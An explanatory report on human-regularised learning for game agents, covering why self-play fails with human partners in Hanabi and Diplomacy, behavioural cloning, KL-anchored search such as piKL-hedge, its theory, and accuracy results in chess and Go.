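# Keeping AI agents close to human behaviour data so that people can coordinate with them

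## Why do agents trained with copies of themselves fail with human partners?

Human-regularised learning is a family of methods for building agents that can work with people. An agent here is a program that chooses actions in a shared task, such as playing a game or driving in traffic. The methods first use records of human behaviour to learn a model of how people act. They then train the agent to improve on that model, with a penalty for moving away from it. Researchers at Facebook AI Research, later Meta AI, did much of the work between 2018 and 2022, mostly on the card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy, and others have since applied the methods to simulated driving. The methods respond to a weakness in the usual way of training strong game-playing programs, which is to have a program practise with copies of itself.

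### A game with two right answers

The weakness appears even in a very simple game. Two partners each choose A or B without talking, and both score 1 if they choose the same letter and 0 otherwise. Always playing A is a perfect strategy if the partner also plays A, and the same is true of B. Each strategy is a convention, meaning one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if both partners follow it.

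A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. This game has only one situation, so a policy is a single number, the probability p of choosing A. If the partner chooses A with probability q, the expected score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Self-play means training an agent with copies of itself as partners or opponents. The copies share the agent's policy, so q = p and the expected score becomes p² + (1 − p)². This is lowest, at ½, when p = ½, and highest, at 1, when p = 0 or p = 1.

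Chance determines which end the training reaches. The gain from raising p a little is proportional to 2q − 1, which is positive whenever the partner plays A more than half the time. Training therefore amplifies any slight lean in the random starting point until the agent plays one letter every time. Another run from a different random start is equally likely to settle on either letter. If the agents are then paired with a person who always plays B, those from half of all training runs will score 1 every time and the rest will score 0.

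More computing power can push p closer to 0 or 1, but it can't show the agent which letter people use, because the rules of the game don't contain that information. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that in cooperative games generally, self-play guarantees nothing about performance with people "even with *infinite* compute and memory". Their clearest example is that an agent that learns to communicate only with its copies will almost certainly not end up speaking English.

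*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018; published at a conference in January 2019) framed the problem in the way later work adopted. It defines a convention as one of several Nash equilibria of a coordination game, where a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no single player can gain by deviating alone. Two conventions are incompatible if mixing players from both no longer gives an equilibrium. The agent's task is to find a best response to the convention already in force where it will be used. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given fixed partner or population. The paper also shows how easily incompatible conventions arise. In a simulated traffic grid with ten agents, twenty training runs produced two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right, and an agent trained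 in one earned less reward when placed with nine agents trained in the other. In another task, a speaker had to point a listener to one of three landmarks using any of 20 symbols. This allows at least 6,840 incompatible codes (20 × 19 × 18), and a speaker and listener that had trained separately could not communicate.

Cross-play, which pairs agents that were trained separately, is an easy test for this fault. In the matching game, self-play scores average 1 and cross-play scores average ½. Researchers call cooperation with unfamiliar partners without prior practice zero-shot coordination. The strict sense of the term, also used in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), covers only partners produced by the same training algorithm, which excludes people.

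### Why chess escapes the problem

Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and two-player poker that needed no information about human habits. All three are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one side wins the other loses. Such games have a minimax policy, whose worst result against any possible opponent is as good as it can be. Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game consists of minimax policies, so it makes no difference which equilibrium self-play reaches. In a balanced game, a player who follows a minimax policy will not lose on average to any opponent, however unusual their style.

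A human's mistakes can help an agent that is playing against them but hurt one that is cooperating with them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. In a competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and takes a branch that guarantees it at least 3 points. The human errs, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative version, the agent assumes its partner will also play optimally and aims for a joint outcome worth 8. The partner errs, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

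The matching game also has a safe policy, which is to toss a coin and score ½ on average with any partner. But a player who knows the local convention scores 1, so worst-case safety is no longer a good measure of how well a policy plays.

The guarantee formally covers only two players, yet self-play has also succeeded in six-player poker. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this success to how adversarial poker is. On their account, the need to cooperate causes more trouble for self-play than the number of players does.

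### Hanabi and Diplomacy

Most of the evidence comes from two games, which differ in how much the players' interests overlap.

Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game. In the standard two-player version, the deck has ten cards in each of five colours: three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Each player holds five cards and sees the partner's hand but not their own. Together they try to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or rank and identifies every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and discarding a card or completing a stack restores one. A wrong play loses one of the team's three lives. Each correct play scores a point, so a perfect score is 25, though some shuffles make it impossible.

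In most of the experiments that follow, a team that loses its third life scores 0 for the whole game. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, let the team keep its points, so their averages are not directly comparable with the others.

Because hints are scarce, good players use conventions that give a hint more than its literal meaning. A hint of "red" can mean "play your newest card" if both partners take it that way. Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained twelve agents by the same self-play method, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partner they had trained with, but only 2.52 when paired with one another. In one such pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

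The same researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club, familiar with Hanabi but not experts, to play with a strong self-play agent. The teams averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The people were responsible for some of this, but probably not most of it, since the same 20 averaged 15.75 over the same decks with an agent trained by another method. The self-play agent was relatively good at playing with other agents, scoring 20.99 in cross-play with ones that differed from it only in their random seed. Playing well with such similar agents may be necessary for playing well with people, but it is clearly not enough.

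More recent results show a gap of similar size. Dizdarević and colleagues tested agents with human proxies, which are agents trained to stand in for human partners. They built the proxies from more than 100,000 two-player games and a smaller set of three-player games. The two-player proxies score about 22.8 when paired with themselves, but a plain self-play agent averaged 10.16 with them, and 6.34 in the three-player game. These averages come from a single training run, so the exact values deserve little weight.

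People can partly make up for this failure by adapting to the agent, but the agent doesn't adapt to them. Carroll and colleagues tested self-play agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks fill pots with onions and deliver soup. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents had learned to use only the top one, and would wait beside it while their partner filled the other. Sixty people recruited online did somewhat better with self-play agents than simulated humans had, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that the people learned the agents' quirks and worked around them.

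Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Each of the seven players controls a European power and starts with three or four supply centres and as many units. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of them with a supply centre, and whoever controls 18 centres wins outright. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit may hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army over water, or support another unit's hold or move, even if that unit belongs to another player. Attacks need support to succeed, so a player without allies makes little progress. In further phases, players retreat, build or remove units. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, and a full action is one order for every unit, so on some turns no computer could list all the possible actions.

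In the no-press variant, players cannot talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves, for example by supporting a neighbour who has not asked for it. Many games end in a draw, and the experiments mostly score those by sum of squares. A player with C centres gets C² divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, their scores are about 66%, 23% and 11%. The seven players' scores always add up to 100%, so the average score is one seventh, or about 14.3%.

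Diplomacy is also zero-sum, but the minimax argument no longer applies with seven players. Two players can do well together at the expense of the other five, and who supports whom is a matter of convention. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) gives the clearest demonstration of the problem. Its agent, DORA, learned by self-play without any human data and was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, it reached an equilibrium far from human play. When one agent built on human data played against six DORAs, it lost by a wide margin. A single DORA did no better than average against six agents built on human data, and it later did poorly among people too. Each kind of agent played well among its own kind, so DORA's weaker results elsewhere were not simply due to a lack of skill.

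### Two remedies that fall short

If these agents fail because they lack information about what people do, the obvious fix is to copy people. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a neural network policy that gives the actions recorded in human data as high a probability as possible. The clone learns people's conventions more or less by construction, along with everything else in the data, including their mistakes.

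A clone often plays worse than the people it copies. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) looks at Maia, a set of chess programs cloned from players at different rating levels. The weakest Maia models seem to play slightly better than the people they copy, because choosing the most likely move averages out mistakes peculiar to individual players. With stronger players this reverses. The model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays much worse than they do, except in very fast games, where people have no time to calculate. In Go, clones of top players have reached only a middling expert level. The likely reason is that strong players look ahead, while a clone has to guess the moves they would choose without looking ahead itself.

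Both effects appear in Hanabi. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) cloned a policy from about 235,000 online games with an average score of 15.88. The clone averaged 19.72 when playing with itself, so at this level averaging away mistakes helped. Dizdarević and colleagues had data from a more expert community, whose released two-player games average 23.37 with no score below 13. Their clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of two-player games with themselves. In the three-player game, for which they had less than half as much data, the clones scored zero in 66% and 76% of games.

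Zeros on that scale suggest a worse problem than a general lack of skill. A clone predicts well in situations that the data cover well. But eventually the clone or its partner makes a mistake that no person in the data made, and the game becomes out-of-distribution, meaning that it is in a situation that was rare or absent in training. A network's output is unreliable there, so the clone's next action is more likely to be wrong too, which takes the game even further from the data. Dizdarević and colleagues observed that pairings with a clone tend to go either very well or completely wrong, which is consistent with this explanation. Carroll and colleagues saw a version of this problem in Overcooked, where their clones sometimes walked into each other over and over until the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone take a random step.

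The other remedy is to use the clone as a practice partner instead of as the agent. The clone is frozen and treated as part of the environment, and reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) finds the policy that scores highest alongside it. The resulting agent is usually called BR-BC, for best response to a behavioural clone. If the clone were a perfect model of people, no other agent could score higher with them. The clone used in Overcooked was imperfect, but with real people the agent trained on it still clearly beat the self-play agents in three of five kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two.

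The agent that scores highest with a clone can do so by exploiting ways in which the clone differs from people. Suppose that in the matching game people play B, and that the clone, being a little noisy, plays B in 90 rounds out of 100. Suppose also that the game has a button that does nothing, which nobody in the data ever pressed. The data then doesn't determine how the clone plays after a press, but say it happens to play B in 99 rounds out of 100. The best response to the clone is to press the button in every round, which gains nine extra points per hundred rounds. A person who sees the button pressed may well take it as a signal to switch, and play A.

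Hu, Wu and colleagues suspect their own BR-BC agent of doing this in Hanabi. It averaged 23.19 with the clone, which they consider suspiciously high for such a mediocre partner. The score alone doesn't prove it, since a better player would raise a weak partner's score anyway. They also warn that people confused by such moves may stop playing normally or give up on the partner altogether. Carroll and colleagues observed a failure more directly when they gave a planning program a clone as its model of the partner, then paired it with a second clone trained on different games of the same kind. The planner did well when it had a correct model of that partner, but got stuck in loops with the slightly wrong one.

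An agent trained as a best response to a clone of human play also learns to expect the clone's blunders. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that people are less prone to terrible moves than their clones are, so the agent will count on mistakes that people don't make and misjudge positions that a competent player would defend successfully.

### Staying near while getting better

Another shortcut is to start self-play from the clone instead of from a random policy. This would work in the matching game, because a policy that starts near "always B" stays there. In a large game, it helps at first, but the benefit fades. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a Diplomacy agent this way and found that it became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. Dizdarević and colleagues likewise report that self-play from a clone, with nothing to keep it close to the clone, ended in policies that were weak,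 incompatible with people, or both. This happens because, as in the matching game, two copies can shift a convention together without losing reward, and the reward gives them no incentive to shift back. In a large game, they can do this in thousands of situations.

Search runs into a similar difficulty. Before choosing an action, a program that uses search simulates several candidates, estimates where each would lead, and uses those estimates to improve on what its policy would have done unaided. This lets it look ahead, which clones can't do, and a few simulated moves are often enough to expose a disastrous one. But if search only maximises reward, its choices can end up far from those of the policy it started with, and so from anything a human partner would recognise.

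All of these attempts use the human data once and do not use it again. Lerer and Peysakhovich had already tried keeping the data in use during training, by adding to ordinary self-play a reward for agreeing with a small sample of observed behaviour. They assumed that the future partners had settled into some equilibrium, so the data were needed only to identify which one. Carroll and colleagues object that people make mistakes and may not be playing an equilibrium at all. Jacob and colleagues propose a method that does not need this assumption. They clone the human players, keep the clone fixed as an anchor policy, and use search to improve on it. The search subtracts from the expected reward a penalty for distance from the anchor, measured by the KL divergence. The agent therefore does what people do when several actions are about equally good, but departs from a human habit that is a blunder,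 because the gain in reward outweighs the penalty.

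## What does it mean, mathematically, to stay close to human behaviour?

The penalty needs a measure of how far an agent's policy lies from the anchor. Write π(a) for the probability that the agent takes action a in a given situation, and τ(a) for the probability that the anchor gives to the same action. The KL divergence of π from τ is then

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / τ(a)),

where Σ adds up the terms for all available actions. For each action, the logarithm compares how often the agent and the anchor choose it, and the sum averages these comparisons over the agent's own choices. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For example, if an agent always takes an action that the anchor takes one time in ten, its divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

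### A price for leaving the anchor

Let Q(a) be the expected reward of action a. The agent of Jacob and colleagues looks for the policy that maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ KL(π‖τ).

The first term is the expected reward. The second subtracts λ units of reward for each nat of divergence from the anchor, where λ is the regularisation strength. With a very large λ the agent copies the anchor, and with λ = 0 it maximises reward alone. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the agent's choices as dividing λ by ten, so λ = 0.1 can penalise divergence strongly in one game and weakly in another.

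The best policy has a simple formula:

π\*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives Q(a) = λ ln π\*(a) − λ ln τ(a) + λ ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it, for any policy π, into

λ ln Z − λ KL(π‖π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only if π = π\*. So π\* is the only policy that reaches the maximum, which is λ ln Z. The formula is a standard result in reinforcement learning, and *Local Search for Policy Iteration in Continuous Control* (Springenberg, Heess and colleagues, 2020) uses it to train simulated robots.

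To illustrate the formula, suppose people choose action A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%, and the expected rewards are 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0 respectively. People seem to be overlooking C, the best action.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from the anchor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Agent, λ = 1 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 1.17 | 0.04 |
| Agent, λ = 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 1.86 | 2.12 |

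At λ = 1, the agent still plays much as people do, though it chooses C more than twice as often. At λ = 0.2, it mostly no longer plays like them.

It is easier to see what is going on by comparing two actions at a time. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another removes Z:

ln(π\*(a) / π\*(b)) = ln(τ(a) / τ(b)) + (Q(a) − Q(b))/λ.

The first term on the right is the strength of the human preference and the second is the difference in reward, divided by λ. People prefer A to C by 14 to 1, and ln 14 is about 2.64. C is worth 1 point more, so the agent prefers C when 1/λ exceeds 2.64, or equivalently when λ is below about 0.38.

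If two actions are equally good, the second term is zero, and the agent chooses between them in the same proportions as people do, however small λ is. This makes the method attractive for coordination, because even a tiny penalty makes the agent follow the local habit when two conventions would work equally well. But whether two actions are equally good for the agent depends on what its partners do.

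An action with τ(a) = 0 has π\*(a) = 0 too, however large its reward, because the divergence is infinite if the agent gives such an action any probability. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this convention for the same kind of penalty. A neural network rarely outputs an exact zero, but very small probabilities have a similar effect. If the anchor gives an action one chance in a billion, that action needs a reward advantage of about 2.1 at λ = 0.1 to be as probable under π\* as one that people almost always choose. Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy agent also faces a strict version of the rule, since its search considers at most 30 likely actions per player on each turn, drawn from the cloned policy, and can never choose any other action.

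The penalty is zero if the agent copies the anchor exactly, so the agent will depart from it only if the gain in expected reward is at least as large as the penalty, λ KL(π\*‖τ). In the example with λ = 0.2, the gain is 0.76 and the penalty is 0.42. Where no action is much better than what people already do, the agent has to stay close to their behaviour.

### Longer games and moving anchors

For a game with many moves, Springenberg and colleagues define the objective as the total of reward minus penalty over all steps, with later steps discounted. The same formula then gives the best policy in each situation, but Q(a) now includes the penalties the agent expects to incur later. The value of being in a situation is λ ln Z, which lies between the average reward of the anchor's choices and the reward of the best action. In the three-action example, it is 1.13 at λ = 1 and 1.43 at λ = 0.2. An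 agent that plans this way assumes it will stay near the anchor in future too, so it doesn't rely on brilliant follow-ups that it would rarely play.

As a shortcut, the Diplomacy agent of Jacob and colleagues applies the penalty only to the current turn and uses a value network trained on human games to estimate how well each player will do from there. Human behaviour therefore influences the agent through both the anchor and the value estimates, which reflect how human games usually continue.

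Many reinforcement learning algorithms use a KL penalty for a different purpose, to keep each update small. They penalise the distance from the agent's own previous policy, and after every update the new policy becomes the reference, so the penalty doesn't keep the agent close to where it started. If the rewards stay the same, k such updates multiply τ(a) by exp(Q(a)/λ) k times, which gives the same policy as a single update with λ/k. In the example, five updates at λ = 1 give exactly the policy for λ = 0.2, and further updates push the probability of C towards 1. An agent that has to stay compatible with humans therefore needs a fixed reference. Springenberg and colleagues draw the same distinction between fixed and moving references. With a fixed reference, the solution is a compromise between reward and closeness, whereas algorithms that also move the reference can converge to the policy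 with the highest reward.

### The matching game with a human anchor

So far, the rewards have been fixed numbers. When the partner is also learning, the reward for each action depends on the partner's policy, and the penalty may no longer be enough to select the human convention. The matching game is simple enough to work out in full. This illustrative calculation is original to this report.

Suppose that people play A 90% of the time, so that τ(A) = 0.9. If the partner plays A with probability p, then choosing A earns 2p − 1 more on average than choosing B. In self-play, an equilibrium is a value of p that is its own best response once the penalty is included. By the formula for comparing two actions, it has to satisfy

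ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln 9 + (2p − 1)/λ.

The left side is called the logit of p. The term ln 9, about 2.2, measures how strongly human habit favours A, and the last term measures the influence of the partner's behaviour.

At λ = 0.5, the equation has only one solution, p ≈ 0.98. If each round of training moves the copies towards their best response, they will end up on the human convention from any starting point.

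At λ = 0.1, there are three solutions: p very close to 1, p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.0004. The middle one is unstable, so copies that start slightly to either side of it move away. The solution at p ≈ 0.0004 is stable, so two copies that start with p below 0.36 will settle on playing B almost every time, despite the penalty. When paired with a person who plays A 90% of the time, such an agent scores about 0.10, while one that had settled on A would score about 0.90.

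The copies can keep playing the wrong convention even though the penalty makes it clearly worse for both. When both play B, each receives 0.77 after a penalty of about 0.23. When both play A, each receives 0.99. But a copy that switched to A alone would reduce its penalty by at most 0.23 and lose nearly all of its reward for matching. To rule out the wrong convention, the penalty would have to be large enough to make switching alone worthwhile.

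As λ rises, the stable solution on B and the unstable one move towards each other until they meet and disappear at λ ≈ 0.18. Above that value, only the human convention is left. A more one-sided habit lowers this threshold, but not by much. If 99% of people's choices were A, the wrong convention would still survive at any λ below about 0.12.

The outcome also depends on where training starts and who the partner is. Copies that start from the anchor, at p = 0.9, reach the human convention at either value of λ, though in a large game this start may protect them less, as it does without a penalty. A weak penalty is risky when the agent and its simulated partners can change together. If the partner is instead a fixed model of people, p stays at 0.9 in the last term of the equation, so both terms favour A and even a very weak penalty gives the right answer.

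### piKL-hedge, step by step

In Diplomacy, all seven players move at once, so no player can judge an action without assuming something about what the other six will do. Jacob and colleagues handle this with piKL-hedge, an extension of an older algorithm called hedge. In hedge, simulated players play the same turn many times and gradually favour the actions that would have served them well. piKL-hedge also gives each simulated player an anchor and a penalty for departing from it.

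1. Each player starts with no information about how well its actions perform.
2. At the start of every round, each player computes a policy from its average rewards so far and its anchor.
3. Each player draws one action at random from its policy, and all of them reveal their actions together.
4. Each player works out what every one of its own actions would have earned against the actions that the others just drew, and updates the average reward Q(a) of each.
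5. After the last round, the algorithm returns the average of each player's policies over all rounds.

The update rule in step 2 is easiest to read in the notation of Bakhtin and colleagues:

π(a) ∝ exp{ [Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)] / (κ + λ) }.

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Here κ = 1/(ηt), where t is the number of rounds so far and η is a learning rate that the programmer sets. This policy exactly maximises the average reward so far, minus λ KL(π‖τ), plus κ times the entropy of π, which measures how evenly π spreads its probability. In the early rounds, when the averages come from only a few random draws, κ is large and keeps the policy spread out. As κ shrinks, the rule approaches the earlier solution, τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ). Without a penalty (λ = 0), the rule is ordinary hedge.

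In the matching game with the 0.9 anchor, λ = 0.5 and η = 1, suppose the partner plays A in the first round. The player's next policy gives A a probability of 0.80, below the anchor's 0.9, because κ is still large. If the partner has played A in nine of the first ten rounds, the probability is 0.96. If the partner keeps to that proportion, the probability after 100 rounds is 0.976, close to its limit of 0.978.

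In their experiments, Bakhtin and colleagues used a κ that shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t, and scaled it to how much the player's rewards vary. They also replaced the single λ with a distribution over several values.

If the anchor is uniform, giving every action the same probability, the penalty contains no information about people and only rewards the agent for spreading its choices. The limiting rule becomes exp(Q(a)/λ). Jacob and colleagues note that the algorithm then moves towards a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey published in 1995. In this equilibrium, players make mistakes less often when those mistakes would lose them more payoff, and they respond to others who err in the same way. A human anchor generalises this model by letting some mistakes be more common than others that lose just as much payoff.

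In the matching game, replacing the human anchor with a uniform one removes the term ln 9 from the equation. For λ above 0.5, each copy then chooses between the two options with equal probability. Below 0.5, this even split becomes unstable, and the two conventions are equally likely outcomes. The human anchor breaks this symmetry, and for λ between about 0.18 and 0.5 it also eliminates the wrong convention.

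### What the theorems guarantee

A player's regret is the extra total it could have earned by using the best single policy in every round, given what the others did, with all penalties included. The main theoretical result about piKL-hedge, proved by Jacob and colleagues, is that regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds T if the learning rate is small enough. The average regret per round therefore shrinks to zero, whatever the other players do. Bakhtin and colleagues later proved a sharper bound that holds for any learning rate. Its main term is at most W² ln T / (2λ), where W is the largest possible payoff in absolute value. That term is large when λ is tiny, but a learning rate proportional to 1/√T then keeps total regret at most on the order of √T.

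Low regret means a player has adapted well to its partners, whether or not those partners behave like people. In the matching game at λ = 0.1, two copies settled on B have no regret, because neither would have done better against the other with a different policy.

In two-player zero-sum games, vanishing regret also means that the players' average policies approach a Nash equilibrium of the game with penalties. Jacob and colleagues show that this is an approximate equilibrium of the original game, in which neither player could gain more than λβ by deviating (taking the larger value if the players differ). Here β is ln(1/τ(a)) for the action with the lowest probability under the anchor. For the three-action anchor above, β is 3.0, so at λ = 0.1 the possible gain is at most 0.30. But if a network gives some action a probability of one in a million, β is 13.8 and the bound is 1.38, which is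 no restriction if rewards run from 0 to 1.

Jacob and colleagues illustrate the trade-off in Colonel Blotto, a two-player game in which each side secretly divides coins among several fields and tries to win the most fields. With ten coins, three fields and a uniform anchor, a larger λ brings the policy closer to the anchor but makes the policy easier for an opponent to exploit.

Diplomacy has seven players, so the stronger result doesn't apply, and vanishing regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a different policy, and a game can have very many of them. Jacob and colleagues prove convergence to a Nash equilibrium only for two-player zero-sum games, though their introduction describes the convergence more broadly.

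Another theorem directly bounds the distance from the anchor. If D is an upper bound on the player's possible rewards, measured from the lowest possible one, and R is the player's regret after T rounds, then the average policy satisfies

KL(π‖τ) ≤ (R/T + D) / λ.

As T grows, R/T goes to zero and the bound approaches D/λ. Jacob and colleagues prove only that the divergence can't exceed D/λ in the limit, although they write that it converges to D/λ. The divergence may be far smaller. For example, it tends to zero when all actions are equally good.

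With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the limiting bound is 10 nats, which is very loose. An agent that always plays an action people choose about once in 22,000 times is 10 nats from the anchor. For the three-action anchor, the bound rules out no policy, since even an agent that always plays C is only 3.0 nats away. In Diplomacy, where scores cannot exceed 1, Jacob and colleagues used λ = 0.1 and also λ = 0.001, for which the same bound is 1,000 nats.

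The theorem shows that closeness increases with λ, but it can't establish that an agent plays like a person at the values of λ used in practice. If such an agent does stay close to people, this is probably because in most situations it would gain much less than D by departing from their habits. Whether this holds depends on the game, the anchor and the reward estimates, and only experiments can settle it. Even a small measured divergence would show only that the agent is close to the clone, which may differ from the people it imitates.

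### Tree search has an anchor built in

In chess and Go, where players take turns and see the whole board, the usual way to look ahead is Monte Carlo tree search. Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero combine it with a neural network that suggests likely moves and estimates who is winning. The program runs many simulations from the current position. In each one, it follows moves it has already explored until it reaches a new position, uses the network to evaluate it, and updates its estimates for all the moves along the way with the result.

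At every position, the simulation follows the move with the highest score

Q(a) + c τ(a) √N / (1 + n(a)),

where n(a) counts the earlier simulations that tried the move, N is the total for the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second part is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely but that the search has rarely tried. At the end, the program's policy is the share of simulations that went to each move. AlphaZero's designers chose this rule by hand, without deriving it from any penalty.

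Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the rule nevertheless comes close to maximising

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ KL(τ‖π), with λ = c√N / (k + N),

where k is the number of available moves. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a short version of the argument. Ignore the 1 in the score's denominator, and write π(a) for the share n(a)/N. The bonus then becomes (c/√N) τ(a)/π(a). If one increases π(a) slightly, the objective changes at the rate Q(a) + λ τ(a)/π(a), and with λ = c/√N this is exactly the score. So each simulation goes to the move whose share is most worth increasing. At the maximum, no such improvement remains, and all the scores equal some common value u. Solving for π(a) gives

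π(a) = λ τ(a) / (u − Q(a)).

Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1. One wins 60% of the time and the other 40%, so their average payoffs are 0.2 and −0.2. The starting policy favours neither. As the simulations accumulate, both scores approach 0.2. The search never stops sampling the worse machine, but that machine's share of the simulations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With c = 1 and correct payoff estimates, the formula gives it a share of about 11% after 100 simulations and 1.2% after 10,000.

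The search matches the formula only approximately, because it can only add whole simulations. Grill and colleagues prove that the search always chooses a move whose current share is no higher than its share in the exact solution. If the exact solution stayed fixed during the search, no share would be off by more than (k − 1)/(k + N) for k moves and N simulations, counting one extra visit for each move. For 30 moves, this limit is 0.36 after 50 simulations and 0.03 after 1,000. They also compared an agent that uses the simulation shares with one that uses the exact solution on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The exact solution was clearly better with five simulations per move, but the difference was small with 50, as one would expect if both optimise the same objective.

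In most game programs, τ comes from the program's own earlier training, and the pull towards it only makes the search more efficient. But if τ is a model trained to imitate human players, the same search becomes human-regularised. The pull applies to both sides at every position in the tree, so the program plans as if its opponent will also stay fairly close to human habits.

In tree search, λ depends on the amount of computation. For a large number of simulations N, it is roughly c/√N, so four times as many simulations halve the penalty. A program that plays in a human way with a short search will therefore drift away from its anchor in a longer one, unless c grows in proportion to √N to keep λ constant. In piKL-hedge, by contrast, the programmer sets λ directly, and extra rounds only bring the result closer to the solution for that λ.

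This kind of tree search is unsound when players move simultaneously or hide information from one another, so Jacob and colleagues, who used it for chess and Go, developed piKL-hedge for Diplomacy.

### The two directions of the penalty

The penalty in tree search is KL(τ‖π), whereas piKL uses KL(π‖τ). The two generally differ. In the three-action example, the policy for λ = 0.2 has a KL(π‖τ) of 2.12 nats, but a KL(τ‖π) of 1.68. They also lead to different policies for the same anchor, rewards and λ:

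| λ | Best (A, B, C) with KL(π‖τ), as in piKL | Best (A, B, C) with KL(τ‖π), as in tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61, 0.27, 0.12 | 0.56, 0.24, 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.08, 0.08, 0.84 | 0.14, 0.06, 0.80 |
| 0.02 | below 10⁻¹⁶, below 10⁻¹⁶, almost 1 | 0.014, 0.006, 0.980 |

The two penalties give fairly similar results at the two larger values of λ. At λ = 0.02, the piKL penalty practically eliminates the two actions that people normally choose, while the tree-search penalty still gives them a combined probability of 2%. They differ because an action's probability falls exponentially with its shortfall in reward under piKL, but only in inverse proportion to that shortfall under tree search.

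The two penalties also rule out different things. KL(π‖τ) is infinite if the agent ever takes an action that the anchor never takes (τ(a) = 0), but dropping a common human action adds only a limited penalty. KL(τ‖π) is infinite if the agent never takes an action that people sometimes take, but it allows the agent to adopt an action with τ(a) = 0 if the reward is high enough. In practice, tree search may never discover such an action, because the exploration bonus for it is zero.

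For coordination, the piKL direction is arguably more natural. A partner has to interpret the actions the agent actually takes, and KL(π‖τ) is small when people commonly take those actions. KL(τ‖π) is small when the agent's policy would predict human play well. Behavioural cloning minimises the same quantity, with human data in place of τ, so this direction may suit a model meant to predict people. Jacob and colleagues say they chose KL(π‖τ) because it made piKL-hedge easier to analyse and implement. In their experience, the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having some reasonable penalty in the search.

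## Does search near a human model predict people better, or only play better?

Researchers compare agents directly with people as well as with the clone. They show an agent positions from recorded games and measure how often its most probable move is the one the person played, which is called top-1 accuracy. In the experiments of Jacob and colleagues, search near a human model made agents much stronger in all four games tested, but clearly improved accuracy only in chess and Go.

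### Chess and Go

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used three of the Maia models from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2020). Each had learned from roughly 10 million games on the website Lichess between players rated in the 1100s, 1500s or 1900s. For Go, Jacob and colleagues trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from the next two years. They added a tree search of 50 simulations per move to each model, using the model both as the anchor and to evaluate positions. At 50 simulations, λ is about one seventh of the exploration constant c.

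| c | λ | Maia1100 accuracy | Maia1500 accuracy | Maia1900 accuracy | Go accuracy | Maia1900 win rate | Go win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 57.8% | – | – |
| 10 | 1.43 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 72% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 58.3% | 80% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 58.1% | 92% | 95% |
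| 0.5 | 0.07 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 57.1% | 94% | 96% |

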